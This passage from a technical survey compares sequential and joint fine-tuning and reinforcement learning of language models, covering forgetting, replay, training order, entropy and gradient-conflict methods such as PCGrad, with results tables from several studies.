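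A few large gains can hide such damage in an average. Suppose a model has a margin of 0.5 on each of four pairs, and after another stage the margins are 4.0, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.3. The average rises from 0.5 to 0.9, but accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Accuracy can also hide changes, since the second pair still counts as a success after losing most of its margin.

Bhandari and colleagues therefore followed individual pairs, using a margin averaged per token so that long answers would not dominate. On HH-RLHF, 39% of the helpfulness pairs improved during harmlessness training even though the average margin fell. The largest losses were among the pairs the model had been most confident about, while the quarter it had been least confident about barely changed on average. On UltraFeedback, the pairs the model had been most confident about gained the most. A developer who checks only a few borderline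 examples could miss either effect.

The study has no joint run, so it cannot show whether training on a mixture would have avoided the losses. The effect of a later stage ranged from removing most of an earlier gain to adding to it, even though the two objectives' gradients were almost perpendicular in every case.

### Mixing supervised data or training on it in stages

Plain SFT can erase an earlier skill almost completely. *SAPD* (2026) trained a model on online shopping, then household tasks, then answering questions with a search tool. The model completed 51.6% of the shopping tasks after SFT on shopping, 22.7% after the household stage, and 2.3% after the search stage. Its success on household tasks was only 7.8% by the end. With the paper's method for learning from recorded agent experience, the same sequence left shopping success at 50.8% and household success at 90.5%. The task sequence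 alone therefore did not determine how much the model forgot.

*Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (Tang, Fang et al., 2026) compared mixing and staging directly. One copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base trained on 421,000 short mathematics solutions and then on 152,000 long reasoning traces, while another trained on both datasets in a single mixed stage. Every model then went through the same RL stage, which rewarded correct answers. The table shows average scores on six sets of competition problems.

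| SFT schedule | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Long traces only | 48.9% | 59.0% |
| Short solutions, then long traces | 48.5% | 51.7% |
| Both in one mixture | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The mixed model trailed the others before RL but overtook them afterwards, so a developer who tested the models only before RL would have rejected the mixture. The two kinds of data use different answer formats, and before RL the mixed model sometimes skipped its reasoning altogether. RL soon restored a consistent format.

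Tang and colleagues attribute the weak sequential result to forgetting. They tested the final models on 100 of the short-solution problems from the training data, and the mixed model solved 68.6% of them, against 59.2% for the sequential one. However, the mixed model's lead on the competition problems was even larger, so it may be better at mathematics in general rather than better at remembering those problems. Forgetting also cannot explain why the sequential model did worse than the one that never saw the short solutions, because if the long-trace stage had only erased the earlier one, the two models should have scored about the same. Training on short solutions first seems to have made the model a worse starting point for later training.

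This experiment used only mathematical training data and a single mixing ratio. With a plain mixture, a model may start to overfit one dataset before it has learned another. *mSFT* (2026) addresses this problem and improved on ordinary joint SFT by an average of 5.4% across collections of 5, 10 and 15 tasks. Training on the tasks one after another did worse as the collections grew.

### When replay helps

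Replay is a compromise for a developer who wants to add something new to a trained model. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested it on a skill that models often lack. For example, a model chooses a candidate who has priority and is then told that the priority no longer applies. It should keep its choice if that candidate also has the highest score.

Park and colleagues trained five models on four datasets of such problems in a fixed order, updating the same adapter throughout. Without replay, the models improved across the datasets, but accuracy on earlier datasets sometimes dropped during later stages. Replaying all the earlier examples prevented most of these drops.

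With full replay, the last stage contained all four datasets, so it was in effect a joint run that started from a partly trained model. Replay also used more compute. The first dataset had 1,000 training examples and the others 500 each, so the four stages together processed 7,000 examples per pass with replay and 2,500 without it. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the extra training.

The timing of replay also matters. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to avoid harmful actions in simulated tasks, and used the model's own answers to unrelated prompts to protect its other abilities. When these answers made up 23% of the training examples from the start, the model scored 69% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and took a lethal action in 5% of one set of tests. When it trained on them only afterwards, it scored 71%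 on GPQA but took the lethal action in 48% of the tests.

In that second version, the unrelated answers acted as one more stage of sequential training. They restored the model's knowledge of science, but the data no longer trained it to avoid harm. The exact size of the difference is uncertain because the two versions came from separate series of runs.

Replay mainly protects the abilities that the replayed examples exercise, and it can increase forgetting of others. When *CapTrack* (2026) added general data to training on legal tasks, this reduced forgetting of some abilities but increased it for others, particularly in the model's behaviour and its adherence to protocols. Developers should therefore test each behaviour that matters rather than rely on one average score.

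*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that replaying the right amount of general data during fine-tuning lowered the loss on the new task's data too. The best amount depended on the task, and a model could tolerate more replay when the new data resembled its original training data.

Developers can also introduce data from a later stage early. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), models with 135 million parameters were trained on some of their post-training data during pretraining. After post-training and further fine-tuning on other data, they retained the post-training material better than models trained on it only during post-training. This held in four training pipelines, though the models are tiny by current standards.

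### Why the results differ

Part of the difference comes from the losses. SFT pushes the model towards the same example answers wherever it starts. DPO with a new reference model at each stage rewards a shift from the model's current position, and these shifts can add up.

Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, worked out the ideal case. If every stage reaches its exact optimum and the reference is reset each time, then

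log π_final(answer) = log π_start(answer) + f₁(answer) + f₂(answer) + … − log Z

where f₁ and f₂ are the shifts that the first and second datasets produce, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The order of the stages doesn't matter because the order of a sum doesn't matter.

Their experiments used IPO, a relative of DPO with the loss (β(r⁺ − r⁻) − ½)² for each pair, where r⁺ and r⁻ are the changes in log-probability of the preferred and rejected answers relative to the reference model. If β is 0.1, the loss is lowest when the preferred answer has gained 5 more than the rejected one. If two datasets contain the same pair with the same label, joint training stops at this gain of 5, while sequential training that resets the reference between datasets reaches 10, so the two schedules can give different models even when nothing is forgotten. If the datasets label the pair in opposite ways,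 the shifts cancel and both schedules end at zero.

This accumulation probably explains part of the UltraFeedback result. The margin for instruction following rose from 8.2 to 15.1 during honesty training, while accuracy rose by only 2.7 points. Much of the increase in margin may come from a second push in the same direction rather than from better judgement.

Tamine and colleagues trained four small models on up to nine sources of preference data in different orders. Changing the order affected the models' preferences at most twice as much as changing the random seed. But all nine sources came from UltraFeedback and used the same kind of quality score, so they were unlikely to conflict much. Order mattered more on HH-RLHF, where the two objectives conflict and training lasts only one pass.

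Schedules also matter less when the objectives train the same behavior. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) trained models to detect paraphrases, using preference pairs that carried much the same information as the SFT labels. SFT alone, DPO alone and two versions of SFT followed by DPO all scored between 89.5% and 90.1%.

Separate stages can even be better when the first prepares the model for the second. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared SFT followed by RL with two methods that combine expert examples and the model's own attempts in a single stage. On Llama-3.1-8B, the combined methods never got above 30% of the training reward in 500 steps. After SFT, RL started at about 60% and kept improving, because the model could already produce many correct answers for RL to reinforce. The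 comparison measured reasoning performance, which both stages were meant to improve. It did not measure whether the model kept a separate behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests.

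## Experiments comparing sequential and joint reinforcement learning

SFT trains on a fixed set of example answers, whereas RL trains on answers the model has just produced. Two studies from 2025 found that RL damages a model's existing skills much less than SFT does. Later experiments with several stages of RL in a row had mixed results. In one, the model forgot little across a series of agent tasks, but in others, a later stage erased most of the gain from an earlier one.

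### Why RL on a model's own answers may forget less

Suppose a model gives a correct answer X to a prompt 30% of the time, a different correct answer Y 10% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. RL that rewards correctness can raise the probabilities of X and Y together, and the model earns the full reward once it gives X 75% of the time and Y 25%. SFT on examples that all use Y has to raise the probability of Y from 10% to 100%. Both models are then always right, but the KL divergence from the original model is 0.92 after RL and 2.30 after SFT.

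In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proved that among models that always answer correctly, the one that keeps the correct answers in their original proportions, as RL does in this example, has the smallest KL divergence from the original model. They also proved that RL converges to the closest always-correct model that training can reach. The second proof assumes that the set of possible models is convex, which is generally not true for deep networks.

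The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use. They did dozens of SFT and RL runs with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping older skills. As RL improved performance on the new task, scores on unrelated benchmarks barely changed. SFT reached similar scores on the new task only by losing older skills, most sharply in mathematics. The RL runs had no explicit penalty for moving away from the original model.

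Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task's prompts, predicts forgetting. A curve fitted to this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in the language models. For the classifier, they also built SFT labels that gave full accuracy with the least possible divergence. Training on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL, so RL's advantage comes more from the answers used in training than from the algorithm itself.

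*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on instruction following, general knowledge and Countdown, a game where the goal is to reach a target number using arithmetic. The answers used for SFT came from a larger Llama model. The table shows how many points each method gained on the training task and how many it lost on average on the other tasks, which included two safety tests.

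| Model and trained task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | RL gain | RL loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
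| Qwen-2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Removing the KL penalty from RL made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. SFT on correct answers that the original model generated once, before training, still caused substantial forgetting. When the model generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT caused little or no forgetting, so limiting forgetting depends on updating the answers as the model changes.

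The two studies agree that a model's own answers matter but disagree about KL divergence, which did not always predict forgetting in Chen and colleagues' runs. Chen and colleagues explain RL's advantage with a simulation in which old knowledge and a new task are two separate peaks in a probability distribution. If the simulated model has only one peak, RL has to move it away from the old knowledge, and it forgets slightly more than SFT. If the model has two peaks, RL moves the one nearest the new task and leaves the other almost intact, while SFT takes some probability from the old peak to cover the new examples.

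Both studies trained a model in a single stage and measured skills it had before that stage. A developer choosing between sequential and joint RL needs to know whether a skill learned through RL survives a second RL stage on something else, which neither study tested.

### Mathematics and chat in both orders

Cai and colleagues compared sequential and mixed reinforcement learning on Qwen-2.5-7B in February 2026. Their mathematics score averages three tests, and their chat score averages a creative-writing score and two comparisons with GPT-4. With two passes per domain, the sequential and mixed runs each took about 480 updates.

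| Training | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 61.3 | 3.3 |
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 |
| 1:1 mixture | 58.9 | 38.0 |

Training on mathematics after chat lowered the chat score by 6.9 points, while training on chat after mathematics lowered the mathematics score by 1.3. The first stage also limited how much the model learned in the second. Training on mathematics and then chat gave a chat score 9.6 points lower than training on chat alone. For mathematics after chat, Cai and colleagues report a gap of 1.3 points in their text, but the scores in their full results differ by 0.9.

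The losses in chat look much larger partly because the chat scale is wider. One chat test is scored from −100 to 100, and mathematics training alone leaves the chat score at 3.3, whereas chat training alone brings the mathematics score to 54.8. Plaut's persistence formula adjusts for this by dividing the remaining gain by the original gain. By that measure, gains in the two domains were about equally durable on this model, with 85% of the chat gain surviving mathematics training and 80% of the mathematics gain surviving chat training.

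The length of each stage also mattered. After four passes on chat followed by two on mathematics, the model scored 61.6 on mathematics and 47.2 on chat, about the same as separate models trained for two passes each. Two more passes on mathematics lowered the chat score to 40.3 without improving the mathematics score. Small differences between these runs may be noise, since doubling the training of the mathematics-only model lowered its mathematics score by a point.

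Joint training on a 1:1 mixture scored below both sequential orders in both domains, although it trailed mathematics-then-chat by only 0.3 points on chat. Cai and colleagues also tried mixtures of 9:1 and 1:9. The mathematics score rose steadily with the share of mathematics data, but even the model trained on 90% mathematics trailed the one trained on mathematics alone. Chat scores did not track the share of chat data as consistently. Cai and colleagues attribute joint training's shortfall to conflict between the two domains' gradients, which their Modular Gradient Surgery method is designed to remove.

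The reference model also differed between the schedules, since Cai and colleagues reset it only between sequential stages, as Nemotron-Cascade's developers do. Their published objective has no penalty for moving away from the reference, but their settings list a penalty weight of 0.001 for chat and mixed runs, and 0.0001 or zero for mathematics. If they applied the penalty, it pulled the mixed run weakly towards the untrained model but pulled the second sequential stage towards a model that already had one of the skills, which would slightly favour the sequential runs.

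### The entropy account

Cai and colleagues explain the limited second-stage gains by entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token:

entropy = − Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each possible token. If two tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69. If one has a probability of 95%, it is 0.20.

In their runs, entropy usually fell during mathematics training and rose during chat training. A model that starts chat training with low entropy writes similar answers each time it gets the same prompt. Their RL algorithm compares eight answers to the same prompt and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average, so the model learns little from eight near-copies. A model that trains on chat before mathematics starts mathematics training with higher entropy and can explore more solutions. They conclude that developers should train first on domains that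 keep entropy high.

Entropy during chat training was lower when mathematics had come first. But this is a correlation, and mathematics training also changes many other things about a model, including its style and answer format. A better test would keep entropy high during mathematics training and then check whether the 9.6-point gap in chat shrinks.

The same experiments on Llama-3.1-8B don't fit the account well.

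| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 32.1 | 31.0 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 36.0 | −0.1 |
| 1:1 mixture | 34.1 | 23.4 |

Starting with mathematics did not limit Llama's chat performance, since its final chat score was slightly higher than after chat training alone. Training on chat first, the order recommended on the basis of the Qwen results, erased the entire chat gain. The better order therefore depended on the model.

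Answer format may also explain some of the forgetting. When Cai and colleagues rewarded only correct answers in preliminary runs on mathematics followed by chat, the mathematics score rose quickly and then fell sharply during the chat stage. When they also required the model to mark off its reasoning and its response in a fixed order, the mathematics score was lower in the first stage but kept rising during the chat stage. The runs without the strict format also used a bonus for high entropy, so the format may not account for the whole difference. Still, the results suggest that a model can score badly on an earlier task because it has stopped answering in the right form.

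### When the order of domains matters

The Qwen and Llama results each compare only two domains. Yang, Wang and colleagues extended the comparison to longer sequences of domains in *When Domains Interact* (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, multiple-choice science questions, logic problems about people who always lie or always tell the truth, and varied puzzles. Each domain had 5,000 problems with answers that a program could check, and training made 15 passes through them.

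Training on mathematics strongly affected science scores, and vice versa. Training on mathematics and then science gave 83.3% on mathematics and 40.8% on science, both slightly better than training on each subject alone. The reverse order gave 77.8% on mathematics and 25.4% on science. The science score was 38.3% after the science stage, so it fell 12.9 points during the later mathematics training.

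Yang and colleagues then tested every order of three domains. The table shows the best and worst orders for mathematics, science and logic.

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate models | 82.8% | 38.3% | 88.1% | 69.7% |
| Logic, mathematics, science | 84.0% | 36.7% | 87.3% | 69.3% |
| Science, mathematics, logic | 78.2% | 27.0% | 63.8% | 56.3% |
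| One mixture | 80.4% | 40.0% | 95.4% | 71.9% |

A second set of runs replaced logic with puzzles. Across both sets, science scores were between 35.9% and 39.4% for the six orders that put mathematics before science, and between 26.3% and 32.4% for the six that put science before mathematics. Mathematics scores were also higher in every run that trained on mathematics before science, so the pattern is unlikely to be noise.

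Training on mathematics and then science gave a final science score 2.5 points higher than training on science alone. This also counts against a general rule based on entropy, in which mathematics training leaves a model too certain of its answers to learn much afterwards. Yang and colleagues do not report why the order matters, but suggest pretraining data, shared knowledge and the dynamics of RL as possible causes.

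The model's answer format may again explain part of the science result. The base model scored about 10%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so it probably often failed to give a valid choice. After training on science and then mathematics, the model scored 25.4%, which is close to guessing. However, logic or puzzle training after science left the science score at 37.5%, so changing tasks does not by itself disrupt the format.

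The mixture had the highest average in both sets, but its lead over the best sequential order was only 0.6 points when the third domain was puzzles. On mathematics, it scored 2.3 points below mathematics-only training when the mix included logic and 2.8 points below when it included puzzles. Its apparent 7-point gain on logic over logic-only training is uncertain, because the logic-only model scored 97.7% on the logic test in the training log, above the 88.1% used as its final score.

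Cai and colleagues found a larger advantage for mixing when they added instruction following as a third domain. Their Qwen mixture averaged 47.3 over the three trained domains, while training on chat, then mathematics, then instruction following averaged 43.5. Swapping the first two stages lowered the average to 15.8, mainly because the final mathematics score was 0.9. That model still scored 35.3 on general-capability tests, higher than the mixture, so it is more likely to have stopped giving usable mathematics answers than to have lost most of its reasoning ability.

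### Agent tasks with little forgetting

Xi, Guo and colleagues reported much smaller losses in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (March 2026). They used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in five simulated environments: shopping online (WebShop), answering questions with a search engine (SearchQA), crafting items in a game (TextCraft), doing household tasks (ALFWorld) and moving objects around a grid (BabyAI).

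They first trained on all 20 ordered pairs of environments. The table averages each environment's results over its four possible partners. Forgetting is how much the first environment's score falls during the second stage. The shortfall is how much lower an environment's score is when it is trained on second than when it is trained on alone.

| Environment | Score when trained alone | Average forgetting when trained first | Average shortfall when trained second |
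|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 86.5 | 0.6 | 3.7 |
| SearchQA | 46.1 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| TextCraft | 80.9 | 5.9 | 0.1 |
| ALFWorld | 92.0 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| BabyAI | 88.8 | −0.7 | 3.7 |

Forgetting averaged 2.0 points over the 20 pairs and exceeded 5 points in only three. The largest loss was 9.3 points, on TextCraft after training on SearchQA. TextCraft had only 100 test tasks and BabyAI 90, so differences of a few points on either could be due to chance.

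In Xi and colleagues' detailed scores, the second environment ended below its single-environment score in 15 of the 20 pairs, although they describe second-stage results as matching or exceeding those of training on one environment. The average shortfall over all pairs was 2.3 points. The BabyAI score was 75.6 when training on ALFWorld came first, compared with 88.8 when agents trained on BabyAI alone. So these agents also had some of the rigidity that Cai and colleagues describe, usually in a milder form.

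Skills that the agents had learned through RL sometimes declined less after further training than skills they had not been trained on. BabyAI training cut the original model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3, perhaps because BabyAI lists the available actions at every step and the agent came to rely on the list. When the agent had already trained on WebShop, BabyAI training left its WebShop score almost unchanged, at 86.4. The 2025 comparisons with SFT measured only untrained skills, so they could not have shown this difference.

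Xi and colleagues also trained on all five environments one after another, in several orders, and compared the results with a joint run on a random mixture of all the tasks. In the two orders they plot, the final scores were comparable to those of joint training, although forgetting was more pronounced on ALFWorld and SearchQA during training. They found that order had little effect on the final results in the trained environments, but they tested only a few of the 120 possible orders.

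### A pipeline that also contains SFT

The four-stage pipeline in *ACLArena* seems to show the opposite. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, search, e-commerce and instruction following, in that order. The model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 6.5% to 25.8% after the first stage and was still 23.3% after search training. It lost the whole gain after the e-commerce stage, falling to 6.0%, then rose to 10.2% during instruction following.

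However, the search and e-commerce stages each began with SFT to teach the model how to call tools, so the training was not purely sequential RL. SFT was added because direct RL on search produced many badly formatted and unfinished answers. The results below help separate the effects of SFT and RL. They show whether each later version of the model would still rank the same next token first in the mathematics-trained model's own AIME solutions. The last column covers the 5% of positions where the mathematics-trained model had been uncertain.

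| After this step | AIME score | Share of uncertain positions with the same top token |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics RL | 25.8% | 100% |
| Search SFT | not reported | 73.8% |
| Search RL | 23.3% | 73.8% |
| E-commerce SFT | not reported | 67.2% |
| E-commerce RL | 6.0% | 67.2% |
| Instruction-following RL | 10.2% | 66.8% |

Almost all the changes in these predictions happened during SFT. The SFT steps also moved the parameters about three to seven times as far as the RL steps. This fits the 2025 finding that SFT disturbs a model more than RL does, and makes the e-commerce SFT step a likely cause of the collapse.

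The changes in predictions don't establish whether e-commerce SFT or e-commerce RL lowered the AIME score, because they don't reliably track changes in that score. Search SFT changed 26% of the uncertain predictions, and AIME then fell by only 2.5 points. E-commerce SFT changed far fewer, and AIME then fell by 17.3 points. Measuring AIME between e-commerce SFT and e-commerce RL would show which step caused the drop. RL alone can also hurt mathematics in this setting. When the original model was trained with RL only on instruction following, with no SFT, its AIME score dropped from 6.5% to zero.

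The last stage contained no mathematics or search training, yet both scores partly recovered. Accuracy on multi-step search questions rose from 9.4% to 25.0%. Instruction-following training may have produced that gain by itself, since it raised the original model's accuracy on the same questions from 11.1% to 25.3%. The AIME recovery is harder to explain that way, because the same training cut the original model's score to zero. Some mathematics ability probably remained after e-commerce training, even though the model no longer used it properly.

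### Why the results differ

The table brings the comparisons together. None of these runs repeatedly cycled through the domains.

| Source and model | Domains | Order | Training given | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-7B | Mathematics, chat | Both orders and mixtures | 2 passes per domain, equal updates | Both orders slightly ahead of the 1:1 mixture, all below separate models |
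| Cai and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics, chat | Both orders and a 1:1 mixture | 2 passes per domain, equal updates | Mathematics first kept both skills, chat first lost the chat gain |
| Cai and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-7B | Mathematics, chat, instruction following | Two orders and a mixture | 2 passes per domain | Averages of 43.5 and 15.8 in sequence, 47.3 in a mixture |
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics, science, logic | All six orders and a mixture | 15 passes, 5,000 problems per domain | Averages from 56.3% to 69.3% in sequence, 71.9% in a mixture |
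| Xi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Five agent environments | 20 pairs, several five-stage orders and a mixture | First stage of each pair run to convergence | Average forgetting of 2.0 points in pairs, five stages comparable to the mixture |
| *ACLArena*, Qwen3-8B-Base | Mathematics, search, e-commerce, instruction following | One order, no joint RL run | RL throughout, with SFT first in the two middle stages | AIME fell from 25.8% to 10.2% |

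Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Cai and colleagues emphasize how far sequential training falls short of separate models, while Xi and colleagues emphasize that it matches joint training. Both can be true, because joint training can also fall short of separate models. In Cai and colleagues' study, the sequential runs on Qwen with two domains also did at least as well as joint training on the mixture. In Xi and colleagues' study, the agents usually scored a little below agents trained on one environment.

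The baseline cannot explain why forgetting was so much worse in some runs. SFT between the RL stages probably accounts for part of the collapse in *ACLArena*, but the math-and-chat and math-and-science runs used only RL and still had large performance losses.

The starting model may matter more. The agents started from an instruction-tuned model, which could already follow a prompt's format. The other experiments started from base models, which had to learn how to present their answers while learning to solve the problems. A later stage can then change how the model presents its answers and lower its score on a task it can still solve. The effect of the strict format reward, the near-zero mathematics score after three stages and the partial recovery on AIME all point to this explanation. None of these experiments tested it directly by training a base model and an instruction-tuned model on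 the same sequence.

Some domains are also easier for a model to tell apart than others. Each agent environment has its own commands and feedback, so a model can learn to behave one way while shopping and another while moving through a grid. This resembles Chen and colleagues' simulation with two separate peaks, where RL left the old peak almost unchanged. Mathematics and chat both require written answers, so a change in general style could affect both. *ACLArena* put all its tool calls into one shared format, and e-commerce training badly damaged search. But the same training also damaged mathematics, which used no tools, so overlap between formats can explain at most part of the damage.

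Conflict between scoring methods, such as the answer check for mathematics and the reward model for chat, is a weaker explanation for the order effects. Mathematics and science both used checkable answers, yet they produced some of the strongest effects.

Shenfeld and colleagues' KL divergence could help test these explanations. If it also determines how much a model forgets between RL stages, then after science training, mathematics training should produce a larger divergence on mathematics prompts than logic training does on logic prompts, because mathematics did far more damage to science. If the divergences are similar, the harm must depend on which behaviours change as well as how much they change.

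For a developer, the risk of choosing a bad training order is a stronger argument for joint RL than joint RL's average score. The best sequence often came close to joint RL and sometimes beat it, but the worst scored 13 points below the best on average across mathematics, science and logic. Finding a good order takes extra runs, and the Llama results show that an order chosen on one model may fail on another.

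## Whether gradient conflict explains the losses, and what removing it achieves

Cai and colleagues attribute the shortfall of joint RL to conflict between the gradients for mathematics and chat. If they are right, removing the conflict should recover some of the lost performance. The evidence is mixed. Measured conflicts are usually small, and a measurement at a single point predicts later damage poorly. Removing conflicts has raised scores in some experiments and lowered them in others.

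### How projection works

Yu and colleagues' method, PCGrad, computes each objective's gradient separately at the same parameters. If the inner product of the two gradients is negative, PCGrad removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

g_A′ = g_A − (g_A · g_B ÷ |g_B|²) g_B

g_B′ = g_B − (g_A · g_B ÷ |g_A|²) g_A

The update then uses g_A′ + g_B′. If the inner product is zero or positive, both gradients stay as they are.

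For the conflicting gradients in the earlier example, g_A = (1, 0) and g_B = (−0.5, 1), the formulas give g_A′ = (0.8, 0.4), perpendicular to g_B, and g_B′ = (0, 1), perpendicular to g_A. The table shows the effect of one small step at a learning rate of 0.1, using half the sum of the two gradients. The table also includes two versions that project only one gradient, which protects the other objective.

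| Gradients projected | Half the sum | Change in A's loss | Change in B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0.25, 0.5) | −0.025 | −0.038 |
| Both | (0.4, 0.7) | −0.040 | −0.050 |
| Only g_B, protecting A | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.050 | −0.025 |
| Only g_A, protecting B | (0.15, 0.7) | −0.015 | −0.063 |

Projecting both gradients seems to help both objectives, but much of the gain comes from taking a step that is 44% longer. Rearranging the formulas shows why. If c is the cosine similarity, then

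g_A′ + g_B′ = (1 − c |g_B| ÷ |g_A|) g_A + (1 − c |g_A| ÷ |g_B|) g_B

With two objectives, the projected update is a weighted sum of the original gradients, with weights that change from one update to the next. Because c is negative, both weights are above 1, and the shorter gradient gets the larger weight. If the gradients are equally long, the weights are equal, and projection only lengthens the step. If c is −0.05 and one gradient is ten times as long as the other, the weight on the shorter gradient is 1.5, while the weight on the longer one stays close to 1.

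Projection therefore matters most when the gradients differ in size. When g_B was three times as long, the ordinary joint update raised A's loss by 0.025. Projecting both gradients lowers A's loss by 0.04 and B's loss by 0.45, compared with 0.49 for B under the ordinary update. With three or more objectives, removing a conflict with one can create a conflict with another, so projection no longer guarantees that every loss falls.

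### What the measurements show

Cai and colleagues compared the mathematics and chat gradients during joint RL. The cosine between them was often negative, their sizes differed, and the amount of conflict varied between parts of the network.

Bhandari and colleagues found much less gradient conflict in sequential DPO. At several points during the second stage, they compared the current gradient with the first objective's gradient on a fixed batch. The average cosine in their eight runs was between −0.007 and +0.028, even though some runs lost much of what they had learned in earlier preference training.

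These findings are compatible. If the cosine between two gradients fluctuates around zero, it is negative about half the time, so the gradients can conflict often even when they are nearly perpendicular on average. The setups also differ, and Bhandari and colleagues measured only the adapter's gradients.

Noise makes small cosines hard to interpret. A gradient from one batch combines the objective's true gradient with random variation from the choice of examples. If the random part were ten times as long as the true part, the measured cosine between two exactly opposed objectives would be only about −0.01. Comparing gradients from two batches of the same objective would show how much noise shrinks the cosine, which would be 1 without noise.

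*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the cosine between the gradient for a user's task and the gradient for safety training while varying the share of harmful examples in the user's data.

| Harmful share of user data | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the safety gradient | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

The cosine reached only −0.16 when every user example taught the model to give harmful answers, which is about as direct a conflict as a developer is likely to meet, so even values near zero can be informative. In Bhandari and colleagues' results, the two most negative cosines came from the two HH-RLHF runs, which lost the largest shares of their earlier margin. Across all eight runs, the rank correlation between the cosine and the percentage change in margin is 0.76, but it falls to 0.48 for the absolute change. Eight runs are too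 few to establish whether gradient conflict causes the forgetting, but these figures don't rule it out.

### Forgetting without visible opposition

Small conflicts can add up. If each update on a new objective raises the loss on the old one by 0.001, the 281 updates in each HH-RLHF stage raise it by about 0.28.

Curvature can also cause damage that a measurement at the start would miss. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, split the damage from later training into two parts:

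change in A's loss = g_A · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the total movement of the parameters during later training, g_A is objective A's gradient before that training, and H is the average curvature of A's loss along the way. If A's training has converged, g_A is close to zero, so the first term is small. The second term depends on the direction of movement. A move of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.01 in a direction with curvature 2, but by 1.0 in a direction with curvature 200.

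As soon as the model leaves A's minimum in a curved direction, A's gradient starts to oppose further movement. Curvature therefore produces a conflict later in the stage, even if there was none at the start. Bhandari and colleagues measured cosines throughout the second stage, so damage from curvature should have appeared as negative values, unless noise hid it.

Adam adds another complication because it rescales each parameter's gradient, so its step can point in a different direction from the gradient. Suppose the gradients are g_A = (−1, 0.1) and g_B = (0.1, 1), which are perpendicular. Adam's first step on B moves both parameters by about the same amount, which raises A's loss.

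Ding and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking with RL on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. The mathematics score fell from 66.5 to 59.9 during the question-answering stage and to 57.7 by the end. To look for the cause, they measured the cosine between the mathematics and question-answering gradients in a separate joint run. Computed over the whole network, it stayed near zero, but the gradients consistently conflicted in some modules, such as the attention block of a particular layer, and consistently agreed in others.

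Any two domains shared fewer than 19% of the neurons that training changed most, but mathematics and question answering shared 51.5% of their most active neurons. Training on one domain can therefore affect another that relies on the same neurons.

To test this, they reversed some of the changes that the question-answering stage had made to the model, without further training. They chose neurons that both domains used heavily, that had changed a lot, and that the two domains pushed in opposite directions. Reversing 1.3% of the network recovered 20% of the lost mathematics performance, while reversing a random selection of the same size recovered none. Reversing 9.8%, including attention weights, recovered 57% and lowered the question-answering score by only 0.13 points.

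This is good evidence that a small part of the network caused much of the damage. The evidence that curvature was the cause is weaker. At the end of mathematics training, the curvature of the mathematics loss was 4.5 to 7.4 times as high along the reversed changes as along random ones, but by the end of question-answering training it was negative. The formula uses the average curvature over the whole path, which was not measured. Each result also comes from a single training run.

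### Interference between consecutive updates

In *One Step, One Lead*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether gradient conflict predicts damage from a single update. They gave Qwen3-4B one update on mathematics followed by one on chat, and repeated this 32 times from the same starting model with different prompts. They measured damage as how much the chat update lowered the probability the model gave to a separate set of mathematics answers.

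Conflict between the two gradients at the starting point did not predict the damage. The rank correlation between conflict and damage was −0.19 for the gradient as a whole and −0.22 for conflict measured separately in each type of module. A useful measure of conflict would correlate positively with the damage.

A measure called backtracking did better, with a correlation of 0.40. It uses tokens that the mathematics update made less probable and the chat update made more probable again. If a token's log-probability falls by 0.2 and then rises by 0.1, it contributes 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and the measure averages these contributions over all tokens.

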